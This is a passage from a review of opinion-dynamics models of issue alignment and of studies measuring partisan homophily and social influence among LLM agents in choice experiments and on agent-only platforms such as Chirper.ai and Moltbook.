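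This version produced a dominant axis, with agents on opposite sides of it. A plausible reason is that clusters under bounded confidence tend to form about two thresholds apart, which puts them on opposite sides of a circle when the threshold is 90 degrees. But Schweighofer and colleagues found that the result was not robust. Random changes of opinion or a more tolerant population favoured consensus. With more issues, most pairs of agents start out agreeing on about half of them, and few are nearly alike or nearly opposite. To get a dominant axis reliably, they extended the model so that agents who disagree on too many issues push each other further apart.

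### Disagreement that fades along one division

Stances on different issues can also line up without a threshold, and even without a preference for similar partners. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) modelled people who don't allow for repetition in what they hear. If two friends pass on a story from the same source, these people treat it as two pieces of evidence. In the model, people's opinions on many issues converge to a single left-right spectrum.

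The process is easiest to follow in DeGroot averaging, in which agents repeatedly take a weighted average of their own and their contacts' opinions. The differences between agents can be split into patterns, each of which keeps its shape and shrinks by a constant factor at every step. (The patterns are eigenvectors of the weight matrix, and the factors are its eigenvalues.) Differences between close contacts shrink fast, while differences between parts of the network with few links between them shrink slowly. After enough steps, only the pattern that shrinks most slowly is still visible, and it is the same on every issue because the network is the same.

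Take again the four agents in two close pairs, but let each give a weight of 0.6 to itself, 0.3 to its partner and 0.05 to each member of the other pair. Differences within a pair shrink by a factor of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 per step, and the difference between the pairs by a factor of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The stances start at 1, 0, 0, −1 on issue A and 0, 1, −1, 0 on issue B, with a correlation of zero:

| Step | Correlation between A and B | Gap between the pairs' average stances |
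|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

Alignment is nearly complete by the third step, when half the original gap between the pairs remains. So sorting can appear on the way to consensus while disagreement is still large enough to measure. Whether it does depends on how much faster the other patterns fade than the slowest one.

Musco and colleagues gave a shorter proof of the general result and stated its conditions. The network must be connected, one pattern must fade more slowly than all the others, and the initial opinions on each issue must contain some of that pattern. Random starting opinions on a realistic network almost always meet these conditions. In their simulations with four issues, agents began with all sixteen combinations of above- and below-average opinions, and eventually only two opposite combinations remained. Because these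 opinions are measured relative to the average, a population sorted in this way may still support every proposal.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee two distinct camps, since the slowest pattern could be a smooth gradient. Musco and colleagues tested for two camps with a measure of bimodality that is about one-third for a bell curve and 1 for two separate points. On the Facebook networks of 100 American colleges, the median value in the long run was 0.92, so opinions on real friendship networks tend to form two clusters. On average, about 95 per cent of a person's contacts ended up on the same side of the mean as that person, although nobody in the model chose contacts by opinion.

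The slowest factor averaged 0.87 across these networks, which reduces the most persistent difference to about 6 per cent of its original size in 20 steps. If agents also stay attached to their initial opinions, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, disagreement lasts but sorting is weaker. A difference that averaging alone would multiply by f at each step settles at (1 − λ)/(1 − λf) of its initial size, where λ is the agents' openness to others. For the four agents and λ = 0.6, this leaves 77 per cent of the difference between pairs and 49 per cent of the differences within them. The correlation between the issues then settles at 0.43 rather than approaching 1.

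Homophily enters this account only through the network, which may have formed because similar people befriended each other. The proof also requires the weights to stay fixed. If agents keep choosing new partners as their opinions change, the patterns change as well, and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem is most relevant to experiments in which researchers assign LLM agents a network, where sorting could appear even if the agents have no preference among partners.

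### Reinforcement between overlapping topics

In averaging models, agents can't become more extreme than the people they listen to. Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of polarized ideological opinions in multidimensional topic spaces*, drop this restriction. In their model, like-minded agents push each other further in the direction they already lean, which is how psychologists describe group polarisation. For two topics u and v, the opinion of agent i on topic u changes at the rate

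dxᵢ(u)/dt = −xᵢ(u) + S Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(t) tanh(α [xⱼ(u) + cos δ · xⱼ(v)]),

and the equation for topic v is the same with u and v exchanged. Its parts work as follows:

- The first term, −xᵢ(u), pulls the opinion back towards neutral, as if the agent gradually forgot it.
- S is the strength of social influence, and Aᵢⱼ(t) is 1 if agents i and j are in contact at time t and 0 otherwise.
- The function tanh turns a partner's stance into a push between −1 and 1, so even an extreme partner has a limited effect.
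- α is how controversial the topics are. A partner with a mild stance of 0.5 on a single topic exerts a push of about 0.02 if α = 0.05 and about 0.9 if α = 3.
- cos δ is the overlap between the topics. If some arguments about one topic also bear on the other, a partner's stance on v affects the agent's stance on u.

Unlike in bounded confidence models, agents in this model choose their partners. At each step, every active agent contacts ten others, choosing each with probability proportional to d^(−β), where d is the distance between the two agents' opinions across both topics. With β = 3, the value Baumann and colleagues mainly used, an agent twice as far away is one-eighth as likely to be chosen. Contacts change much faster than opinions, so an agent hears from many partners before its own stance moves far.

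Simulations with 1,000 agents ended in three different ways:

| Controversy (α) | Overlap (cos δ) | Variance of opinions on each topic | Correlation between topics | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | about 0.04 | 0.01 | consensus near neutral |
| 3 | 0 | about 7 | 0.02 | four camps, one for each combination of stances |
| 3 | 0.71 | about 11 | almost 1 | two camps, for both or against both |

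Homophily lets opposing camps survive by keeping them out of contact, but sorting appears only when the topics overlap. Without enough homophily, agents on controversial topics still become extreme, but they all end up on the same side. Homophily is as strong in the middle row as in the last, and agents choose partners by their similarity on both topics, yet they form four camps instead of two and the topics remain uncorrelated.

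When two topics overlap, an agent who is for one and against the other sends a weaker signal on both, because each stance partly cancels the other. An agent who is for both sends a stronger signal. Agents with mixed stances therefore reinforce each other less than consistent agents do, and in the simulation the groups with mixed stances ended up empty.

For a very large population with strong homophily, Baumann and colleagues derived the level of controversy at which consensus breaks down:

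α_c = 1 / (2S m ā (1 + cos δ)),

where m is the number of agents that an active agent contacts and ā is the average rate at which agents become active. More contact, stronger influence and more overlap all lower this level. If 2Smā = 1, consensus breaks down at α = 1 for unrelated topics, and at about 0.59 for the overlap of 0.71 in the simulation.

Baumann and colleagues conclude that opinions on barely related topics are more likely to align if the topics are more controversial. Their equations imply that controversy helps move agents away from consensus, but not that it always increases sorting. Suppose the overlap is only 0.1 and 2Smā = 1. At α = 1, the approximation allows only the two consistent camps. At α = 3, the mixed camps are stable too, because their members now influence each other at almost full strength despite the slight conflict between their stances. If agents start with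 all four combinations, controversy can therefore preserve the mixed camps as well as the consistent ones.

Opinions on two unrelated topics can align if both topics overlap with a third. When Baumann and colleagues simulated this case, all three pairs of topics reached a correlation of almost 1. When the third topic was unrelated to the others, the correlations were between 0.11 and 0.17. So an experiment that measures stances on two issues could find sorting that comes from a third issue the agents discussed but the researchers didn't measure.

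Baumann and colleagues also compared the three outcomes with 67 questions from the 2016 American National Election Study, a survey of US voters. Opinion was divided on transgender people's use of bathrooms and on a wall at the Mexican border, and views on the two issues correlated at 0.44. Opinion was also divided on whether voting is a duty and on Barack Obama's health care law, but views on those two correlated at only 0.03. The model can produce both patterns, but this is weak evidence for it because the survey didn't record who talked to whom and nobody had measured the overlap of the topics separately. If one infers the overlap from the correlation, the model can fit almost any pair of questions.

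Free choice of partners isn't essential to the result. In *Ideological polarization in static networks*, Di Ciocco, Pérez-Martínez and colleagues (2025) applied the same influence rule to a fixed random network of 10,000 agents with about ten contacts each. Homophily only determined how much weight an agent gave to each contact. They again found consensus, four uncorrelated camps and two aligned ones. They also found a fourth outcome, in which agents split on one topic and agreed on the other. It tended to occur with moderate homophily and unrelated topics, and it lasted a long time, though it was not strictly stable. A population in this state is clearly polarised, but there is almost no disagreement on the second topic that could align with the split on the first.

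### Traits that stay fixed and arguments that serve twice

Two logically unrelated issues may still align if both are connected to a personal trait that rarely changes. In *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?* (2015), DellaPosta, Shi and Macy examined 22,572 correlations between pairs of items in the US General Social Survey from 1972 to 2010. They found links between lifestyle and political ideology, most of which demographic differences alone could not explain. In their simulations, homophily and influence greatly amplified even very small initial affinities between lifestyle and ideology.

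The simulated agents belonged to a fixed network of close-knit groups. They were more likely to interact with contacts who resembled them in politics and lifestyle, and they could adopt these contacts' lifestyle preferences. Their political views never changed, so they kept returning to the same kind of partner however much their other preferences changed. DellaPosta and colleagues describe the same feedback for demographic traits, whose influence on opinions grows as people interact with their peers.

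A calculation with a simpler rule than theirs shows how strong the amplification can be. Suppose 51 per cent of liberals and 49 per cent of conservatives prefer lattes, and the two groups are large and equal in size. The correlation between politics and coffee is 0.02, which almost no survey would detect. In each round, every agent asks three random members of its own group and adopts the majority preference. The correlation rises to 0.22 after six rounds, 0.66 after nine and almost 1 after twelve. If a second preference, such as one for a kind of music, starts with the same slight tilt, it also becomes almost perfectly correlated with politics. The correlation between coffee and music therefore rises from about 0.0004 to almost 1.

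The result depends on two assumptions. First, each agent copies a majority. If it instead copied one random member of its group, the group's share of latte drinkers would stay the same on average, and only random drift could separate the groups. Second, agents hear mostly from their own group. If more than one in six of the agents they ask belong to the other group, a small difference between the groups shrinks instead of growing.

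One might expect the remedy for too much contact with the other side to be stricter partner choice. *Effect of Network Homophily and Partisanship on Social Media* (2026) tested whether that helps, using a model of this family with 196 agents. Each had one fixed political affiliation and ten lifestyle preferences, with ten options for each preference, and followed eight others. In one condition, the program replaced the accounts an agent followed at random. In another, agents unfollowed accounts that were too dissimilar and then followed others with whom they shared at least one preference. The study measured sorting as the share of lifestyle preferences that two agents from the same political side had in common, minus the share for two agents from opposite sides. It also varied how much weight agents gave to politics and how little difference they tolerated:

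| Partisanship | Random replacement | Choice by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Firm | 0.13 to 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Extreme | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.14 |

Moderates who met random partners reached consensus, sharing about 99 per cent of their preferences even with the other side. When they could choose partners, they settled among people with the same politics, and the two sides developed different lifestyles. Choice had the opposite effect on extreme partisans, who shared only 24 per cent of their preferences with their own political side when they could choose, compared with more than 99 per cent when partners were replaced at random.

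The unfollowing rule explains this reversal. Shared politics was not enough for extreme agents. They also needed to share three to five of the ten lifestyle preferences, whereas two random agents share one on average. The population broke into small groups, much as Tan and Cheong's agents did when they required closeness on every issue. Free choice of partners can therefore create sorting or prevent it, depending on whether agents choose mainly by one stable trait or require agreement on nearly everything. The exact thresholds are specific to this model, and the study did not estimate them from people's behaviour.

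Arguments can link issues as well. In Banisch and Olbrich (2018), in *An Argument Communication Model of Polarization and Ideological Alignment*, agents don't exchange stances. They exchange beliefs about facts, each of which an agent takes to be either true or false. The attitude of agent s to issue i is the sum

oₛ(i) = Σₖ aₛₖ cₖᵢ,

where aₛₖ is 1 if the agent believes fact k and 0 if not, and cₖᵢ, between −1 and 1, is how strongly that fact speaks for or against the issue. At each step, one agent tells another whether it believes a randomly chosen fact. The second agent adopts that belief if the two agents' attitudes are close enough, and then works out its own attitudes again.

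Agents with similar attitudes share facts that support those attitudes, so the two sides come to believe different things. Agents don't need to be biased in how they weigh evidence for this to happen, since they all agree on what each fact implies. If some facts bear on two issues, the division on one carries over to the other. Banisch and Olbrich consider several kinds of homophily, including one in which agents choose whom to listen to based on a single politically charged issue. Their other attitudes then depend on which facts circulate among agents who agree about that issue.

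In one of their examples, each of two issues has four relevant facts. Two of these facts are shared, and each supports one issue and counts against the other. If all the facts count equally and agents start with random, unrelated beliefs, their attitudes on the two issues have a correlation of −0.5 before any discussion. Discussion can then strengthen this correlation.

LLM agents also exchange arguments in words, so this model is closer to their conversations than models in which agents average numbers. A persuasive argument about economic growth may change an agent's stance on both taxes and immigration, whichever issue was under discussion. In this model, as in that of Baumann and colleagues, the links between issues are part of the content and are the same for everyone, so the same stances should end up together every time the simulation is run, unlike in chance alignment.

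### A preference for consistent partners

*Attraction by pairwise coherence explains the emergence of ideological sorting* (Zimmerman, Pedraza and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that homophily is not a complete explanation. It builds on earlier experiments in which pairs of people discussed political topics and then rated each other. People liked partners who agreed with them. Beyond the effect of similarity, they also liked partners on their own political side more if those partners' views were consistently left-wing or right-wing.

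Agents in the model have a stance of −1 (left), 0 (undecided) or 1 (right) on each of two issues. When two random agents meet, the probability that one influences the other is

P = (1 − k) × similarity + k × coherence.

Similarity falls from 1 for identical opinions to 0 for opposite opinions on both issues. Coherence is 1 if the partner is on the same political side and consistent on both issues, 0.5 if the partner is on the same side but undecided on one issue, and 0 otherwise. The number k sets the balance between similarity and coherence.

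Suppose an agent leans right on the first issue and is undecided on the second. One possible partner is right-wing on both issues, and another is right-wing on the first and left-wing on the second. The two are equally similar to the agent, so with pure homophily (k = 0) each has a 75 per cent chance of influencing it. With k = 0.5, the consistent partner's chance rises to 87.5 per cent and the mixed partner's falls to 37.5 per cent, so undecided agents tend to adopt consistent positions.

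Zimmerman and colleagues wrote equations for the average share of each type of agent in a large population. With k = 0, consistent and mixed agents follow the same equation, so their numbers, equal at the start, stay equal. In the version where dissimilar agents push each other away, everyone ends up with a definite view on both issues, and half are consistent, as they would be if the issues were unrelated. As k grows towards 1, so does the final share of consistent agents. In another version, dissimilar agents ignore each other, and any k above zero eventually turns all the agents with a view on only one issue into consistent agents. If opinions start evenly spread, this raises the consistent share among agents with a definite view on both issues from 50 to 75 per cent.

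They then compared the model with surveys of 24,035 people on 67 controversial topics. For every pair of topics in a dataset, they calculated the share of consistent answers among people with a definite view on both. Simulations with homophily alone gave an average share of 0.52, slightly above 0.5 because they counted whichever combination was more common as consistent. Ten of the twelve political datasets scored significantly higher than this, and none of the non-political ones did. The fitted value of k was also higher for datasets that a separate group of respondents judged more political (rank correlation 0.62).

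This is good evidence that political opinions are more sorted than this form of homophily can explain, but much weaker evidence that a taste for consistency is the cause. Zimmerman and colleagues fitted k to a single number per dataset, the amount of sorting, so any other process that sorts opinions would also have produced a higher k. They acknowledge that other mechanisms may contribute. The model also has the labels "left" and "right" built in from the start, so it can explain how a familiar set of views spreads but not how those views came to be grouped together.

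Their negative result also does not extend to every model with homophily. Homophily fails to sort opinions in their model because nothing distinguishes consistent from mixed agents when k = 0, and all four combinations of definite stances can survive. Baumann and colleagues found the same four camps, with a correlation of 0.02, when their topics did not overlap. But homophily can produce sorted camps if only two camps remain, as in Axelrod's model with two-sided issues or bounded confidence with two clusters. Which combinations survive is then a matter of chance, whereas the same political views go together in survey after survey.

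For LLM agents, a preference for consistency could be particularly easy to mistake for homophily. Models learn from text written by people who already know which views usually go together, and an agent may find a familiar combination more convincing or more natural. To separate the two preferences, an experimenter could offer an agent two equally similar partners, one with a conventional set of views and one with a mixed set. The mechanisms also differ in what should happen when the same experiment is repeated from new random starting opinions:

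| Mechanism | What it needs besides homophily | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alignment of clusters (Tan and Cheong's stricter rule) | Agents choose whom to hear on all issues together, and few clusters survive | Expected r² of about 1/(K − 1); the stances that go together vary between runs |
| Slow fading of disagreement (DeMarzo and colleagues) | Repeated averaging on one fixed network for all issues; homophily is optional | Near-perfect correlation while disagreement shrinks; the pairing depends on the starting opinions |
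| Reinforcement (Baumann and colleagues) | Controversial topics that overlap, directly or through a third topic | Two extreme camps with the same pairing in every run; without overlap, four uncorrelated camps |
| Fixed traits (DellaPosta and colleagues) | A trait that influence can't change, and a small initial affinity or imbalance | Unrelated preferences line up with the trait; very strict partner choice can prevent this |
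| Shared arguments (Banisch and Olbrich) | Facts that bear on more than one issue | The facts determine the pairing, and some correlation exists before discussion |
| Preference for consistency (Zimmerman and colleagues) | Agents who know which views conventionally go together and favour partners who hold them | Sorting in the conventional direction; with similarity alone, consistent and mixed agents are equally common |

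## Whom LLM agents choose: choice tests and agent-only platforms

The classical models that rely on homophily assume that agents prefer similar partners, but for LLM agents this preference has to be tested. A model trained to be helpful to everyone might have no such preference, or it might reproduce the human preference described in its training text. Researchers have looked for it in choice tests, where they show an agent some candidates and ask it to pick, and on agent-only platforms, where they record who follows or answers whom.

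### Choosing by label

In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) had four models build social networks one member at a time. Each network grew from four members to 350, all running on the same model. Each member had one label, such as "liberal" or "conservative". A newcomer saw the ID, number of connections and label of up to 50 randomly drawn members and had to pick three as contacts. The models made more than a million such decisions across all the networks.

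Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measured homophily with the assortativity coefficient. For two groups it comes to

r = (S − E) / (1 − E),

where S is the share of ties that link members with the same label, and E is the share to expect if ties ignored the label. If both groups have equally many ties, E is 0.5. A coefficient of 0.96 then means that 98 per cent of ties stay within a group, and 0.24 means that 62 per cent do. The results for four of the labels were:

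| Model | Political orientation | Age | Religious practice | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.01 |

Llama's figure for gender may be a misprint, because it repeats the number in the neighbouring cell of the published table. Politics is the only label by which all four models separated the network almost completely. The values for education, ethnicity and social class were between 0.35 and 0.97, depending on the model.

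Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also labelled members as having "active" or "passive" interests, but dropped this label from their main analysis. GPT-4o Mini and Claude tended to choose members with the opposite label (−0.22 and −0.32), Gemini leaned towards the same label (0.28), and Llama showed no preference. If the models had only matched words in the prompt, they would have favoured members who shared this label as much as those who shared any other. They seem instead to have used what they had learned about which differences matter to people. The ties between men and women suggest the same. Male newcomers picked female members more often than female newcomers picked male members, and in the networks checked for this, female members had 7.4 connections on average and male members had 4.5.

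The coefficients measure how consistent the preference is, but not how strong it is. A newcomer needed only three contacts and usually had about 25 candidates from its own camp, so even a slight preference, applied every time, would have produced a coefficient near 1. Popularity competed with this preference to some extent, because newcomers who saw no labels mostly picked the best-connected members. But an agent could usually find well-connected members in its own camp, so it gave up little by choosing only from that camp.

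### Choosing by stated belief

Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025), in *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, used LLM agents to repeat an experiment that the psychologists Milton Rokeach and Louis Mezei published in 1966. A participant discusses a topic with four people, two of the participant's own race and two of another. One person of each race agrees with the participant and the other disagrees. The participant then chooses two of the four to join for coffee or, in another version, to work with. A participant choosing at random among the six possible pairs would have about a 17 per cent chance of picking the two people who agreed with them.

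In the original study, people picked that pair in 20 to 40 per cent of cases when the choice was about coffee and in 58 to 62 per cent when it was about work. Averaged over all versions, GPT-3.5 picked it in 93 per cent of cases, Qwen 2.5 in 67 and Llama 3 in 66. So these models chose by belief more consistently than people had, even when that meant choosing someone of another race. Borah and colleagues found similar results when they replaced race with age, gender or an arbitrary group name, and when they replaced the stated beliefs with Democratic and Republican personas.

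The prediction about sorting also depends on agents' choices carrying over from one subject to another, and another experiment by Borah and colleagues comes close to testing this. Fifty agents with political preferences watched four sources express political views and solve an abstract puzzle. The task was to judge whether a sentence contained a "Merlin" pattern, but the correct answers were assigned at random, so an agent could do well only by learning which sources were usually right. Some sources agreed with the agent's politics 80 per cent of the time but did no better than chance at the puzzle. Others agreed 20 per cent of the time but were right about the puzzle 80 per cent of the time.

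When agents had to choose between these two kinds of source for help with the puzzle, all three models chose the politically similar one at least 70 per cent of the time. Their confidence also rose more often after they consulted a similar source. People made the same mistake in the study on which the task was based. This is direct evidence that political agreement can determine whom an agent consults about something unrelated, which is the kind of link Axelrod's model depends on. Political issues have no answer key, so on those agents would not even have accuracy as a reason to consult the other side.

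Both studies, however, asked the model to play a person. An agent told to be a Republican may choose Republican company because that fits the character. This does not change who connects to whom in a simulation, but the homophily may disappear without a persona.

### The same choices as people, from further away

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, compared models' choices with those people had made in an earlier experiment. Participants in that experiment rated their belief in a statement from 0 to 4, saw other participants' ratings, could revise their own, and then chose whom to follow. Each completed three rounds, about either immigration or oil and fuel. Proma and colleagues gave 12 open models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 of these participants and took each "digital twin" through the same steps, showing it the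 ratings of the original human peers. This produced 1,023 samples per model.

Two measures describe the choice of whom to follow. The follow signal is the average initial rating of the peers an agent follows:

F = (1/n) Σ xⱼ, summed over the n peers it follows.

The belief distance, |F − xᵢ|, is the gap between that average and the agent's own initial rating. Only the distance depends on the agent's own view.

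A twin can therefore match its participant on one measure but not the other, even when both follow the same peers. Suppose a participant rated a statement 3 and followed two peers who rated it 3 and 4. The participant's follow signal is 3.5 and the distance is 0.5. If the twin rated the statement 1 and followed the same two peers, its follow signal would also be 3.5, but its distance would be 2.5.

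Proma and colleagues could analyse the follow choices of nine models, as the others did not support the required output format. The models' follow signals correlated strongly with those of the human participants. However, the average distance between the chooser's own view and the views of the chosen peers was 0.95 for people and higher for seven of the nine models, up to 1.60. The difference was statistically clear for five models. Llama 3 8B chose peers who were clearly closer to its own view than people did, with an average distance of 0.86. Proma and colleagues conclude that the models imitate people's selections but not their homophily.

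Neither measure has the baseline this conclusion needs. A twin picked from the same candidates as its human counterpart, so if most candidates in a round had given high ratings, the follow signals of both would have been high even if they had picked at random. The distance depends heavily on where an agent starts. Two-thirds of the statements were false, and the reasoning models, perhaps because they recognised this, started with an average rating of 1.45, against 2.25 for people. An agent that starts near the end of the scale will be far from most candidates, regardless of whom it prefers to follow.

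A rough calculation shows that a larger distance from one's partners isn't proof of weaker homophily. If an agent's choices have nothing to do with its own rating, the mean squared distance is at least the variance of its ratings plus the squared gap between its average rating and that of its peers. For the model gpt-oss-120b, assuming that the peers averaged about the same as the human participants, this gives a root-mean-square distance of at least 1.80, compared with an actual figure of about 1.35. For people, the minimum is 1.25 and the actual figure was 1.23. By this standard, the model chose closer peers than chance would give it, and may have been more selective than people. The comparison is only approximate, because a false statement may lower the ratings of agents and peers together.

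The twins also conformed more than people did. Proma and colleagues correlated the gap between an agent's initial rating and its peers' average with how far the agent then moved. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55. Some of this effect may be artificial too, because the initial rating enters both quantities. A model that happened to give an unusually high rating at first and a more typical one later would seem to have moved towards its peers. A control in which agents rated again without seeing their peers' ratings would show how much of the movement was due to influence.

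### Realistic homophily with the wrong neighbours

A population of agents can have a realistic amount of homophily overall and still give individual agents the wrong friends. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2026) based 100 personas on respondents to a US election survey. Each persona listed age, gender, race, education, state, religion and 2020 vote. Five models chose each persona's friends from among the others, considering candidates either one at a time or in lists of 5 to 50. The survey had also asked respondents how many of their friends and relatives were Democrats and how many were Republicans, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all).

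A prompt with seven traits is a harder test of political homophily than one with a single label, because the other traits can also affect the model's choice. Vote still had considerably more effect than the others. Gender had almost no effect on friendships, while race, education and religion had more when the lists were long. The effect of vote varied with the model and the format, and for some models it was stronger when the persona mentioned the vote first. Mistral 7B accepted almost everyone when it considered candidates one at a time, so its choices could show almost no homophily. A preference may appear in an agent's network only when the agent can choose a limited number of friends.

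The two Llama models and the larger Qwen model divided friendships by party more sharply than in the survey. Llama 3.1 70B gave personas too many friends from their own party and too few from the other, each by more than a full point on the five-point scale. Mistral and the smaller Qwen model mainly gave personas too few Republican friends, even when the persona was Republican. Larger models did not match the survey more closely than smaller ones.

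Tonin and colleagues then compared pairs of networks that came from the same model and differed by less than 0.02 in political assortativity. The same persona could be connected to quite different personas in the two networks, with average differences of up to about one point on the survey's scale. This also held for networks that resembled real friendship networks in number of ties, clustering and other structural features.

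Assortativity is an average over the whole network, so it can hide differences between agents. Suppose two parties are equally large and every agent has ten friends. In one network, each agent has eight friends from its own party. In another, half of each party has ten such friends and the other half has six. In both, 80 per cent of ties are within a party and the coefficient is 0.6. But in the second network, half the agents have no friends in the other party and the rest have four. This matters for sorting because, in the earlier example of liberals who drink lattes, a small difference between two groups grew only if fewer than one in six contacts came from the other group. Every agent in the first network is above that limit, while half of those in the second are far below it.

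These choice tests used small, open or older models, and none used a leading model of 2026. The models differed enough from one another that the figures may not hold for newer ones.

### Who follows whom on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is a social platform similar to X on which every user is an LLM agent. A person writes a short backstory for an agent, which then acts without further instructions. At each turn it picks from a list of actions, such as posting, searching, replying, following and unfollowing. It has to come across other agents before it can choose them as partners, because no researcher gives it a list of candidates.

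In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Farnoosh Hashemi and Michael Macy analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024. They represented the average content of each agent's posts as a vector and compared the vectors. Agents in the same community of followers were 1.22 times as similar as agents from different communities. When Hashemi and Macy looked only at the moment one agent followed another, they found that agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow a similar agent. The similarity was mostly in topics and wording. An agent whose backstory is about cats will search for posts about cats and find other agents who write about them, whether or not it prefers similar agents.

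Connected agents also grew more alike, with their similarity rising about sixfold in a year. Similarity also rose among 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so backstories can't fully explain the increase. Hashemi and Macy consider it consistent with social influence but say that establishing a cause would take an experiment. Alternatively, all the agents may have drifted towards a common style. A program for detecting machine-written text recognised the posts more easily as the year went on, which such a drift might explain. Comparing connected agents with unconnected ones of the same age would help separate the two explanations.

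For politics, Hashemi and Macy had GPT-4o Mini classify posts that contained political terms as liberal, conservative, moderate or unclear. This gave 1,988 agents with a clear leaning, of whom 1,678 were liberal and 310 conservative. Some of their figures suggest strong political homophily and others suggest very little:

| Measure | Chirper.ai | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ties within a side, relative to expectation | 1.23 | 1.40 |
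| Ties between sides, relative to expectation | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Political assortativity | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Polarisation index | 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.42 |

The number of ties each side had may explain the apparent conflict. If every agent had the same number of ties and politics played no part, about 74 per cent of ties would link agents on the same side, because most agents were liberal. If the two ratios in the table compare actual ties with those expected from group sizes, they imply that the actual share was about 91 per cent. Assortativity also takes into account how many ties each group has. A value as low as 0.13 would fit if conservatives, who were 16 per cent of the agents, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the ends of ties. On this reading, ties between liberals and conservatives were rare mainly because conservatives had few ties of any kind, and politics had only a weak effect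 on who followed whom.

The high polarisation index needs similar caution, because Hashemi and Macy left out agents whose average leaning was close to neutral, which makes the population look more divided than it is. Homophily in abusive language was also weaker than among people. Assortativity by whether an agent had posted something toxic was 0.06, compared with 0.13 to 0.15 in two human networks.

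Agents separated almost completely by politics in the choice tests, but not on a platform where politics was one topic among many and they had to infer each other's views from posts. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but one plausible explanation is that political labels were more visible in the choice tests, where the prompt gave each candidate's politics and little else.

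### Selection that comes and goes

*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* tracked selection and influence week by week, using 1.5 million original posts from about 20,000 English-language agents on Chirper.ai. GPT-4o Mini scored each agent's weekly posts from 0 (most masculine language) to 100 (most feminine). Individual scores fluctuated considerably, but in every week agents were more similar to those they followed than in randomly rewired networks.

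To measure selection, the researchers estimated how the difference between two unconnected agents' scores affected the odds that one would follow the other by the next week. In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation lowered the odds by 17.5 per cent. In the next eight weeks there was no clear effect, and from week 17 to week 32 agents were slightly more likely to follow agents whose writing differed from their own. Homophilous selection returned towards the end of the year.

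For influence, they estimated the equation

ΔXᵢₜ = φ Xᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + γ X̄ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + αᵢ + τₜ + εᵢₜ.

Here ΔXᵢₜ is the weekly change in agent i's score, and X̄ is the average score of the agents it follows. φ measures an agent's return to its own usual style, and γ measures its movement towards the style of those it follows. αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between agents, τₜ for anything that affects all agents in a given week, and εᵢₜ for chance. The estimate of γ was near zero at first and clearly positive only from week 33 to week 48.

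While agents were choosing dissimilar partners, the network as a whole remained homophilous because it still contained all the earlier ties. A snapshot of a follow network therefore can't show what agents currently prefer. Sorting needs selection and influence together, but here they were strong at different times. A change in the platform's models around July 2023 may have affected both selection and influence.

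### Conversation without much influence on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a platform for agents modelled on Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topical communities. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, asked whether its agents adapt to one another. For each comment on another agent's post, they compared the commenter's previous 20 posts with its next 20. If the exchange had influenced the commenter, its later posts should have been closer in content to the post it had answered. On average they were no closer, and the distribution of changes looked much the same as for random posts from the same day that the commenter had not replied to.

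Votes did not noticeably change what agents posted either. Li and colleagues divided each agent's history into blocks of ten posts and checked whether the next block moved towards the posts with the most votes and away from those with the fewest. The shifts were centred on zero and barely distinguishable from those measured after shuffling the votes. Agents that posted a lot were especially stable. Over time, agents were as likely to move away from the platform's average content as towards it.

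These measures can miss a change of stance. An agent that argues for a carbon tax and later argues against it is still writing about carbon taxes, so the content of its posts may look almost the same. Li and colleagues rule out only a substantial average shift in subject matter and wording, where influence was visible on Chirper.ai.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, examined 148,000 agents during the platform's first month and found that their posts had little to do with their personas. They counted a post as matching its author's persona if the two were more similar than 95 per cent of randomly paired posts and personas. Chance alone would make 5 per cent of posts match, and the actual rate was 5.8 per cent for posts and 11 per cent for comments. Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity between persona and content fell from 0.51 on the first day to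 0.48 by the seventh.

The figure for posts may be too low, because more than half of all posts in the dataset were standardised commands for trading a token, most of them published on a single day. These commands can't reflect a persona, so they would have lowered the match if the comparison included many of them. The figure for comments is probably a better guide, and it is also low.

Feng and colleagues also report that agents posted more after their most popular post and then strayed further from their personas. This need not contradict the finding that votes had no effect, because the two studies measured different things. An agent can post more often without imitating its successful posts. Similarity to personas was also falling anyway, so a decline after a popular post may not be a response to it.

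If peers and personas explain little of what agents write, other parts of their setup may explain more. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes earlier work in which the behaviour of Moltbook agents depended mainly on a configuration file called SOUL.md and only slightly on social feedback. Some agents can edit this file themselves, and researchers could easily mistake the resulting personality changes for social influence.

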